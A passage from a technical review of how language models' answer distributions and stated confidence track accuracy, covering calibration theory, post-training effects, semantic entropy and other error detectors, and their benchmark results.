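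The rest of their argument is a conjecture, and they prove only weaker versions of its claims. They assume that if a small change to the network would reduce the loss, pre-training will have found it. Whether the adjustment needs only a small change depends on what the network can compute in advance. To make "1912" less likely, the network must change the probability of the first token, which might be the "It" of "It opened in 1912" or of "It opened in 1913". It therefore needs an estimate of which answer its reply will give before it has written anything. With such estimates throughout the reply, a small extra circuit could make the adjustment.

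The theory thus predicts that a model trained with log loss will be calibrated on questions that resemble its training text, if it can predict its own answer distribution from the question alone. It doesn't have to know the right answer. A model can plausibly meet this condition on trivia, but probably not on a maths problem that it solves step by step, because the final answer depends on reasoning it hasn't written yet.

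The prediction covers only the most frequent answer, so it doesn't imply that answers like "1908", with an agreement of 0.1, are right 10% of the time. It also applies only to sampling at a temperature of 1, since a lower temperature would raise the agreement for "1912" but not its accuracy.

### Testing the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and two of maths problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level). They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1. The prompts asked for a word or phrase, a full sentence or, for maths only, a chain of thought.

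| Model and reply style | Result |
|---|---|
| Base, phrase or sentence | Nearly always well calibrated |
| Base, chain of thought | Underconfident |
| Post-trained, phrase or sentence | Often overconfident |
| Post-trained, chain of thought | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Base models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones. They get fewer answers right, but their sampled answers agree correspondingly less. Base models that reason step by step are underconfident on GSM8K because the most frequent answer is almost always right but has only a weak plurality. Reasoning errors scatter the other samples across different answers. Choosing the most frequent answer therefore works well, but the share of samples that agree on it underestimates its accuracy.

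To test the condition about self-prediction, the researchers trained a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the model's answer distribution on GSM8K from the question alone. Calibration error was high where the add-on predicted poorly. But most of the poor predictions came from chain-of-thought replies, which the researchers already expected to be miscalibrated, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems. The one exception, the smallest model answering in full sentences, is more persuasive because it was both hard to predict and badly calibrated, which its reply style alone would not have suggested.

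Their most informative comparison for post-training uses three versions of Mistral-7B. One is the base model, and another adds supervised fine-tuning, which continues training with log loss on example dialogues. The third adds direct preference optimization (DPO) after fine-tuning, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. This suggests that the damage comes mainly from training without log loss rather than from teaching the model to act as an assistant, though the comparison covers only one family of small models.

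### What earlier experiments showed

Evidence that base models are calibrated is older than this theory. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on a large collection of multiple-choice questions. When the prompt listed the options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. The results depended heavily on format, and replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse because the models chose that option too rarely.

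They then had models judge their own answers. The prompt gave a question and an answer the model had sampled, and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability of "A" is called P(True). Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was reasonably calibrated, and answers the 52-billion-parameter model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them, in effect giving it the result of a small resampling experiment, helped further on short answers.

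P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction the model makes before it sees any answer. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained the model, with an added output, to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. It was less reliable across other tasks, with an AUROC of 0.93 for arithmetic but 0.62 for grade-school maths problems and 0.61 for guessing the missing last word of a passage. P(IK) also responded to context. Adding a Wikipedia article with the answer to the prompt raised it from 18% to 78% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013.

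A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. One test of this compared two models trained on different data. On questions that only the first model got right, its average P(IK) was 46% and the second model's was 41%. On questions that only the second model got right, the first model's average was 41% and the second's was 48%. So P(IK) does reflect what the particular model knows, but apparently only slightly.

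Kadavath and colleagues also measured the entropy of 200 sampled answers, without grouping them by meaning. Entropy helped separate right answers from wrong ones on trivia questions. On programming problems, it became less useful as models grew, because larger models wrote many different correct programs. The researchers concluded that entropy was not a robust measure of what a model knows.

Log loss trains a model to match what people have written, which may not be true. If most documents give the wrong year for the station, training with log loss pushes the model towards confidence in the wrong year. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Kadavath and colleagues had found good calibration there, but they used lettered options, which show the model the correct answer alongside the popular one.

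### Calibration before and after post-training

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plots the probabilities that the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 gave to the letters A to D against how often each option was right, on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal that represents perfect calibration, while the post-trained model's calibration is much worse. OpenAI also found that the two versions scored equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. Post-training seems to have changed the probabilities a lot without changing how many questions the model got right.

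Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar loss of calibration in models they trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards replies that people are likely to prefer. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely undid the loss, and the same value worked on three different sets of questions. This suggests that training had sharpened the models' distributions fairly uniformly, much as a temperature of 0.4 would. The fix is practical for multiple-choice answers but probably not for free text, which would become incoherent at 2.5.

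Recent comparisons agree with the GPT-4 plots. In the six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models covered by *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but raised ECE by 13.1% and the Brier score by 6.5%. Adding the chat template, the markers that divide a dialogue into turns, raised ECE by another 2.74%. The assistant format therefore had a small effect of its own here, although the Mistral comparison might suggest that it is harmless. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the dialogue presents it as their own than when the user supplies it.

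### How preference training narrows the distribution

In RLHF, developers fit a reward model $r$ to people's choices between replies. They then adjust the network to earn high reward, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from its starting distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best solution is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

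If every answer earned the same reward, the distribution wouldn't change. *Verbalized Sampling*, an anonymous conference submission, argues that rewards are not neutral in this way, because people prefer text that is typical. It models the reward as true usefulness plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

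Among equally useful answers, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature. To test for the bias, the researchers examined 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more typical reply more helpful, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. The amount of sharpening also depends on $\beta$, so we can't predict it from these estimates alone.

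A rater who can't check when the station opened has no reason to prefer any of the three years. Suppose typicality breaks the tie and the exponent is 2.5, which corresponds to the temperature that restored calibration in the Anthropic experiment. The answer distribution then changes as follows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of 1912, 1913 and 1908 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.84, 0.15, 0.01 |
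| Entropy | 0.90 nats | 0.47 nats |
| Chance that ten draws all give 1912 | 0.6% | 18% |

The model has learned nothing about railways, and its most frequent answer is still "1912". If the base model was calibrated, the most frequent answer on questions like this one is still right 60% of the time, but its agreement is now 84%. Single draws do get somewhat more accurate, because the unlikely answers come up less often. If all three of the original probabilities were calibrated, a random draw was right 46% of the time before and is right 55% of the time after.

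Sharpening of this kind does less harm to discrimination. If the same exponent applies to every question, questions with more agreement before sharpening will mostly have more agreement after it. This may be why researchers can still use semantic entropy to identify doubtful answers from post-trained models. Sharpening causes more trouble when agreement is already high. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 and only one rival, sharpening raises its probability to 0.996, so ten draws would all agree 96% of the time, compared with 35% before. Small samples would then give the same score to many questions that sampling the base model could have distinguished.

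Narrowing also occurs when there is no right answer to learn. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) studies how base and instruction-tuned models choose a number. It computes the probability of each number directly instead of sampling, which separates the model's own probabilities from the effects of the sampling settings. For numbers up to 30, nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 typically moved only about 3.5% of the probability, so the uneven choice came almost entirely from the model.

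*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) subtracts a base model's weights from those of its instruction-tuned version, then adds varying fractions of the difference back to the base model. In Qwen2.5, the distortion grew steadily as the fraction increased, even beyond the full difference. Instruction tuning thus seems to change the spread of answers by degrees.

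### How rewards for right answers narrow it

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a reply scores 1 if a program judges its final answer correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model gives the three years calibrated probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its expected reward is $0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46$ if it samples from them, and 0.6 if it always answers "1912". A right-or-wrong reward therefore favours always giving the best guess, unlike log loss, which favours probabilities that match the evidence. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as an incentive to guess when uncertain.

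The reward also doesn't depend on how wrong answers are distributed. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* that a wrong reply scores zero whether or not the other wrong replies agree with it. Training can therefore produce a model that repeats one wrong answer, and its samples then agree just as they would on a correct answer.

Any mixture of correct reasoning chains earns full reward, so *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) overstates the case in arguing that the best possible policy always produces a single chain. Narrowing to one answer is harmless on a question that the model learns to answer, because agreement and accuracy approach 100% together. It becomes a problem if the tendency to settle on one answer spreads to questions that the model can't answer.

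Measurements of how much this happens are mixed. Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with this kind of reward and tested it on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as ECE over only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Their confidence score doesn't measure agreement between samples, so the result is only indirect evidence about resampling.

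Yu and colleagues measured the spread of answers and defined confidence as $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the semantic entropy. This gives a confidence of 0.41 in the railway station example. They trained a Llama model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and tested it on that dataset and three others.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 18.8%, 30.8% | 0.295, 0.257 |
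| TriviaQA | 66.8%, 68.5% | 0.077, 0.090 |
| MS MARCO | 35.8%, 35.1% | 0.200, 0.228 |
| NQ-Open | 44.9%, 45.1% | 0.119, 0.169 |

Calibration improved on the training dataset, where the model's answers became more accurate, but worsened on the others, where accuracy hardly changed. This is what we would expect if the model learned to commit to an answer more readily than it learned facts. But average ECE barely changed for the Qwen (0.259 to 0.258) and Mistral (0.201 to 0.206) models. The starting models were probably already assistants, so much of the narrowing in the spread of their answers may have happened during earlier post-training.

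### Widening the distribution again

Yu and colleagues added a second reward that depends on the other replies to the same question. A correct reply earns the share of the others that agree with it, and a wrong reply earns the share that disagree. In the running example, if the station opened in 1913, each "1913" reply would earn 0.22, each "1912" reply 0.44 and the single "1908" reply 1. This reward alone would favour a rare mistake over the right answer, so they kept the reward for correctness as well. With equal weights, the totals are 1.22 for "1913", 0.44 for "1912" and 1 for "1908".

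Average ECE fell to between 0.108 and 0.130 for the three models, and discrimination improved. In a model trained this way, agreement among its answers tracks accuracy partly because developers rewarded the model for this and partly as a by-product of predicting text.

Li, Dai and Li fine-tuned models on varied phrasings of correct answers, without penalizing wrong answers that agree. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.732 to 0.805, and adding a DPO stage that favoured varied sets of answers raised it to 0.839. However, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which also uses log loss, reached 0.803 without any effort to diversify the answers.

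## When resampling works and when it misleads

Farquhar and colleagues popularized semantic entropy with experiments published in *Nature*. They took 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia (TriviaQA), general knowledge (SQuAD), biomedicine (BioASQ), Google searches (NQ-Open) and arithmetic word problems (SVAMP). Six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, answered each question in one sentence. The researchers withheld the background passages that come with some of the datasets because the models made too few mistakes with them.

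The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Score | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, from ten samples | 0.790 |
| P(True), with up to 20 worked examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the network's final hidden state | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy performed consistently across model families and sizes, with averages between 0.78 and 0.81. Most of its advantage over ordinary entropy must come from grouping answers by meaning, since that is the main difference between the two scores. The trained classifier did even worse on datasets it had not seen in training, whereas semantic entropy needs no training.

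A classifier can in principle learn to detect any kind of mistake, while semantic entropy detects only answers that vary. Because semantic entropy outperformed the classifier, Farquhar and colleagues infer that arbitrary errors make up a large part of what models get wrong. The inference is reasonable for these tests, but they withheld the passages, which probably made such errors more common than they would be for a model with access to documents.

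### Results on newer benchmarks

Later comparisons are less favourable. In their OpenHalDet benchmark, Li and colleagues tested detectors on four Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The sampling methods all used the same five draws at a temperature of 1. The results below are the published AUROC values for some of the methods, averaged over the four models.

| Method | Question answering | Maths | Summaries | Tool calls |
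|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.62 (Llama only) |
| SelfCheckGPT with an NLI model | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Stated confidence | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Token probabilities of one answer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Model judges its own answer true or false | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on hidden states | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

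The probe performs best overall, but it has an advantage because the benchmark sets aside 60% of each dataset for training. More surprisingly, the average token probability of a single answer beats semantic entropy in all four columns, with a fraction of the compute. Even stated confidence slightly outperforms semantic entropy on question answering.

The samples were still informative. On maths problems, simple word overlap scored 0.74 using the same samples that gave semantic entropy 0.56. The maths replies contained chains of reasoning, and a likely explanation is that two chains rarely imply each other even if they end in the same number. Grouping complete replies by meaning would then treat nearly every reply as a different answer.

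Several differences could explain why semantic entropy's score fell from 0.79 to about 0.62 on question answering. OpenHalDet used half as many draws and a broader mix of questions, including multiple choice and common misconceptions. Its models are also newer, and post-training may have narrowed their answer distributions more. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this last explanation. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models on TriviaQA, measuring how well semantic entropy ranks questions by the probability a model gives to the right answer. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, instruction tuning lowered the result from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 14B, but raised it from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B.

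Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested four models in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In every language, probes (classifiers trained on the models' internal activations) did better than two sampling methods, semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT. But the probes needed training examples in the language being tested. On questions about capital cities, a probe trained only on English had an average AUROC of 0.80 in English but was close to chance in Urdu.

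People who use a commercial model through its public interface usually can't train such a probe, so the tests by Arana and colleagues are more relevant to them. With five draws per prompt, the entropy of the final answers had an AUROC of 0.80 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.79 for GPT-4o mini and 0.64 for GPT-4o. The tests used only 130 prompts per model, and GPT-4o made so few mistakes that its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 0.77. The study therefore can't show whether resampling works worse for better models.

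### The same wrong answer every time

Resampling can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, whether the error comes from the training documents or from post-training. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 random samples and the greedy answer all mean the same thing.

On errors that stayed the same across samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 across four models and two datasets, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, no right answer can have less, so the score can at best tie them. If 20% of the right answers vary between samples, the AUROC is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.4$.

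The results for other methods are therefore more informative. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors. For a probe trained on one dataset and tested on the other, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.79 on these errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors. So the network's activations contain some sign that a repeated answer is wrong, but a weaker one than for answers that vary.

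Tan and colleagues also compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Suppose a small model answers 60% of questions correctly, makes inconsistent errors on 30% and makes self-consistent errors on 10%, while a larger model answers 80% correctly and makes each kind of error on 10%. Resampling could detect three quarters of the small model's errors, but only half of the larger model's.

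The number of self-consistent errors depends on the sampling settings, and these experiments used a temperature of 0.5. If a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.9 and one other answer with probability 0.1 at a temperature of 1, 15 draws will all agree 21% of the time at that temperature, but 83% of the time at 0.5. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would probably have produced varying answers for some of the errors in the study.

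Ma and colleagues found that nearly half of unanimous answers were wrong on some datasets. Semantic entropy is always zero for unanimous answers, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. The energy score that Ma and colleagues proposed had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67, which is better but still too low to rely on for a single answer.

A model may also repeat a wrong answer to a question that it can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, then asked them again after some distracting text, such as a message from someone who wants help with a big school project. When the model now gave a wrong answer, they measured its certainty in three ways, including semantic entropy. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers passed the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. *HACK*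 (2025) reports a similar range of 9% to 43%.

Some of these answers counted as "certain" under a low threshold. For one measure of the base Mistral model, the first token needed a probability of only 0.5. Still, the errors recurred more often than chance would predict. In Llama's answers to TriviaQA questions, the sets of low-entropy errors under two different distracting texts overlapped by 17%, compared with 3% for randomly chosen errors. The models also made these mistakes with more confidence after instruction tuning. About 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the tuned version's had at least 0.9.

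These experiments suggest that researchers can partly fix the problem by varying the surrounding text as well as the random seed, just as they can vary the wording of the question.

### Asking a different model

Another possible remedy is to compare the model with others, which may have learned different mistakes. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. They passed the first model's answer to a second model, the verifier, and trained a probe on the verifier's activations. The final score was a weighted average of this probe's output and that of a probe on the original model:

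$$s = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{original}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{verifier}}$$

Adding the verifier raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from about 0.75 to 0.83 on average, for probes trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Part of the improvement may have come from using a more capable model. In one test, with Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier for Qwen2.5-7B, the best value of $\lambda$ was 1, so the original model's activations contributed nothing. Verifiers with only 3 billion parameters also raised the AUROC, but by just 0.01 to 0.02.

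*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the text of the answers. The method measures how similar a model's answers are to each other and to the answers of other models of about the same size. The gap between the two similarities is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is added to the usual disagreement within a model. If one model always answers "1912" and the others always answer "1913", the disagreement within the model is zero but the gap is large. In tests with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers, the combined score ranked answers better than disagreement within a model alone. The gap was especially useful for flagging wrong answers that a model repeated.

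The main weakness of this remedy is that models learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. People who compare two leading models may therefore get less independent evidence than they expect, particularly if both come from one company.

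*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Forecasting may exaggerate the correlation, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Questions about settled facts, such as the year a railway station opened, don't have this effect, but if the station's Wikipedia article has the wrong year, several models may well repeat it.

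### Questions with several right answers

Disagreement can also cause false alarms, as with the Dickens novels. To study such cases, Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the distance between the correct distribution of answers, $p^*$, and the model's distribution, $p$:

$$\mathrm{EU} = \mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_k p^*_k \ln \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}$$

If a question has one right answer, $p^*$ gives that answer a probability of 1, and the formula reduces to $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. For the railway station, this is 0.51 nats if the right year is 1912, 1.20 if it is 1913 and 2.30 if it is 1908. It can't be lower than 0.51 for any year, because the model gives no year a probability above 0.6. High entropy therefore guarantees some epistemic uncertainty. A model that is confident and wrong has high epistemic uncertainty despite its low entropy, but this can't happen often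 if the model's average loss is low.

The guarantee no longer holds when a question has several right answers. If the correct distribution over the three Dickens novels matches the model's 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If the only good answer were *Oliver Twist*, it would be 2.30 nats. The model's distribution is the same in both cases, so no score computed from that distribution alone can distinguish them, even with more samples or a better test of meaning. Tomov and colleagues prove that this holds for any answer distribution.

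To test this in practice, they needed questions with a known $p^*$. They took questions from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often English Wikipedia supports each acceptable answer. They searched for passages containing the question's keywords and a candidate answer, then used an entailment model to check that the passages state the fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions.

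The table shows how well different scores ranked questions by epistemic uncertainty. Each range covers six models, except in the last row, where the score for each model type comes from three models together.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
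| Probe (small neural network) | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Semantic entropy was close to chance on MAQA* and somewhat better on AmbigQA*. Iterative prompting was meant to handle questions with several right answers, but it did no better. It puts a wrong answer into the prompt and measures how much the model's answers change, on the theory that they will change less if the model has solid knowledge. Disagreement among models, a promising way to catch repeated errors, was useless on MAQA* because two models can give different answers that are both acceptable, such as when they recommend different novels.

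These results depend on an unusual standard for success. A model that answers "heat" 98% of the time and splits the rest between fuel and oxygen is always right about the fire triangle, but its distribution is far from Wikipedia's, so the formula gives it an epistemic uncertainty of 1.9 nats. A model that gave the right year for the station a probability of only 15% would score the same. The benchmark therefore tests whether a score detects departures from the reference distribution, which many users may not care about. Tomov and colleagues' proof doesn't depend on the Wikipedia counts. They got similar distributions from two other collections of text, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that ideal models would converge on these frequencies.

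Every component of the fire triangle is a correct answer to a clear question, so a clarifying question wouldn't help. For such cases, Tomov and colleagues suggest training models to represent their uncertainty explicitly, for example by predicting two answers jointly. Seeing the first answer should change the model's prediction of the second only if the model is uncertain about the distribution of answers.

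### Long answers and agents

Long texts rarely match in full, and when every sample forms its own group, semantic entropy is at its maximum whether the texts are good or bad. This may be why it scored only 0.53 on summaries in the OpenHalDet benchmark. But no method in the table above exceeded 0.63 on summaries, so a better way of comparing samples would probably solve only part of the problem.

Splitting a text into claims and resampling each one works better, at least for biographies. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies and labelled each claim true or false. Semantic entropy separated the two groups better than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But once they discarded the most doubtful 20% of claims, the claims that P(True) kept were slightly more accurate than those semantic entropy kept.

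Resampling is also harder to use with agents, systems in which a language model plans and acts over many steps, for example by searching the web or running programs. Two runs can take different actions and both succeed, or take nearly the same actions and differ in the one that matters. An agent may also send emails or delete files, so repeating a run just to measure uncertainty isn't always possible.

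Resampling single steps is easier, but it can miss earlier mistakes. Suppose an agent is writing a history of the railway station and wrongly notes at step 2 that it opened in 1912. At step 10, it has to calculate the station's age. If we resample only step 10, all ten samples may agree because they all use the wrong year from step 2. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that errors in a run are correlated because each step depends on the agent's own earlier output. Resampling the model also doesn't measure the uncertainty that comes from unreliable tools and changing websites.

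Even well-calibrated scores for individual steps are hard to combine into a score for the whole run, because errors may be correlated. Suppose a run has 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of being right, and succeeds only if every step is right. If errors are independent, 36% of runs succeed. If all the errors occur in the same runs, 95% succeed. If no run contains more than one error, every run contains exactly one, and none succeed.

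Lin and colleagues therefore propose measuring calibration at several checkpoints along a run. They tested this on four models with tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all checkpoints hid overconfidence that appeared late in the runs. There is much less evidence on resampling for agents, since most research on uncertainty still deals with single questions. In OpenHalDet's test of tool calls, semantic entropy scored 0.60 and 0.63 on the two Llama models, while the best probe for each scored 0.93 and 0.88. These are the probes' best results in the benchmark, but they are weak evidence about runs with dozens of steps.

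### When the test itself is wrong

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels marking answers right or wrong, which a program usually assigns. Liang and colleagues, citing Santilli and colleagues (2025) and Janiak and colleagues (2025), complain that papers often don't state their criterion for correctness. Some papers require an exact match and others accept any answer with the same meaning, yet researchers compare the results as if they measured the same thing.

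Random mistakes in labeling answers right or wrong make every method look worse. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. They checked this rule by hand and found it correct in over 95% of cases in English and over 88% in the other languages. If right and wrong answers are equally common and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of 0.95. If 12% are wrong, it would have an AUROC of 0.88. So part of a difference in AUROC between two languages could come from labeling mistakes.

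Label errors that depend on the same property as the uncertainty score are more dangerous, because they can make a useless method look good. Suppose the reference answer is "1912", and a program marks an answer as wrong if it shares too few words with the reference. "1912" passes, but "The station opened to passengers in 1912" fails, because only one of its seven words matches. A longer answer also tends to have a lower total probability, so it gets a higher uncertainty if the score is based on that probability. In a test where every answer is actually correct, such a score could reach an AUROC of 1 only because it tracks length.

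A test can overstate how well resampling detects errors if the same model groups the samples and checks them against the reference. If the model treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, it may put them in separate groups, which raises the entropy, and also mark the full date as wrong. The test then counts a correct answer as a successfully detected error.

In one part of the study by Arana and colleagues, the uncertainty score was not independent of the labels. They gave the models instructions such as listing three colours in a particular format, and a program checked whether each reply complied. They recorded the result of this check as the "answer", so the entropy depended on how often the replies passed. The AUROC was 0.96 on these tasks, compared with 0.66 for multiple-choice questions and 0.68 for maths problems. The lower figures are better estimates of how well resampling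 works when no program is available to check the answers.

OpenHalDet's main results contain more than 500 AUROC values. Many are barely above 0.5 and none are below it, which is odd because chance alone should have put some of the weak results below 0.5. The software may reverse any score that ranks answers backwards, which would require knowing the right answers and would slightly inflate the weakest methods' results.

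### What a split or unanimous sample can show

Disagreement is most informative for short questions with one right answer, when the samples contradict each other and the test for whether two answers mean the same thing is reliable. For the railway question, at most one of 1912, 1913 and 1908 can be right. If the model's true probabilities of giving those dates are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a single reply can't be right more than 60% of the time. Calculating this limit doesn't require an answer key, and the limit is a good reason to look the date up.

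Unanimous samples don't guarantee any minimum accuracy. Ten replies of "1912" could all be right or all be wrong. How far to trust them depends on how often the model has been right on similar questions when its samples agreed, and only a test with known answers can establish that.

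## How well models state their confidence in numbers and words

Sampling a model's answer ten times can show that it is unstable, but most people see only one reply. The easiest way for them to learn more is to ask the model how sure it is. The model generates this statement of confidence as text, just as it generates its answers, so the statement may not match the model's accuracy or the spread of its answers. Most studies of confidence stated as a number compare it with accuracy, while studies of hedging phrases more often compare them with how well the sampled answers agree.

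### Ways of asking for a number

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) and *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) together tested how well models state their confidence in numbers and words.

| Request | Possible reply about the railway station |
|---|---|
| Answer and confidence together | "1912, 90%" |
| Answer first, confidence in a second turn | "1912", then "90%" |
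| Confidence in a separate conversation that shows the question and the answer | "85%" |
| Confidence in each step of the reasoning, which the experimenter multiplies | 95% for each of three steps, so 86% overall |
| Several guesses, each with a probability | "1912, 60%; 1913, 25%; 1908, 5%" |
| A phrase from a fixed list | "1912, likely" |

Several of these formats borrow from human psychology. People often find other people's mistakes more easily than their own, so one format moves the confidence question to a separate conversation. People also become less overconfident when they consider alternatives, so another has the model give several guesses. Multiplying confidence over steps is cruder, because it lowers the number for any long piece of reasoning, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Ten steps at 95% each give about 60%.

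*Verbalized Sampling* also prompts models for several answers with probabilities, but to get more varied text from post-trained models. In creative writing, it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity.

### Early results: better calibration, weak discrimination

Tian and colleagues tested five post-trained models on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). They compared the models' stated confidence with a baseline they call the model's conditional probability. Because token probabilities were not available for most of the models, they estimated this baseline from sample agreement, drawing ten answers and taking the share that matched the most common one.

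Each cell of the table gives three calibration errors (ECE), one each for sample agreement, stated confidence in a single guess, and stated confidence in the best of four guesses.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.265, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.440, 0.372 |
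| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

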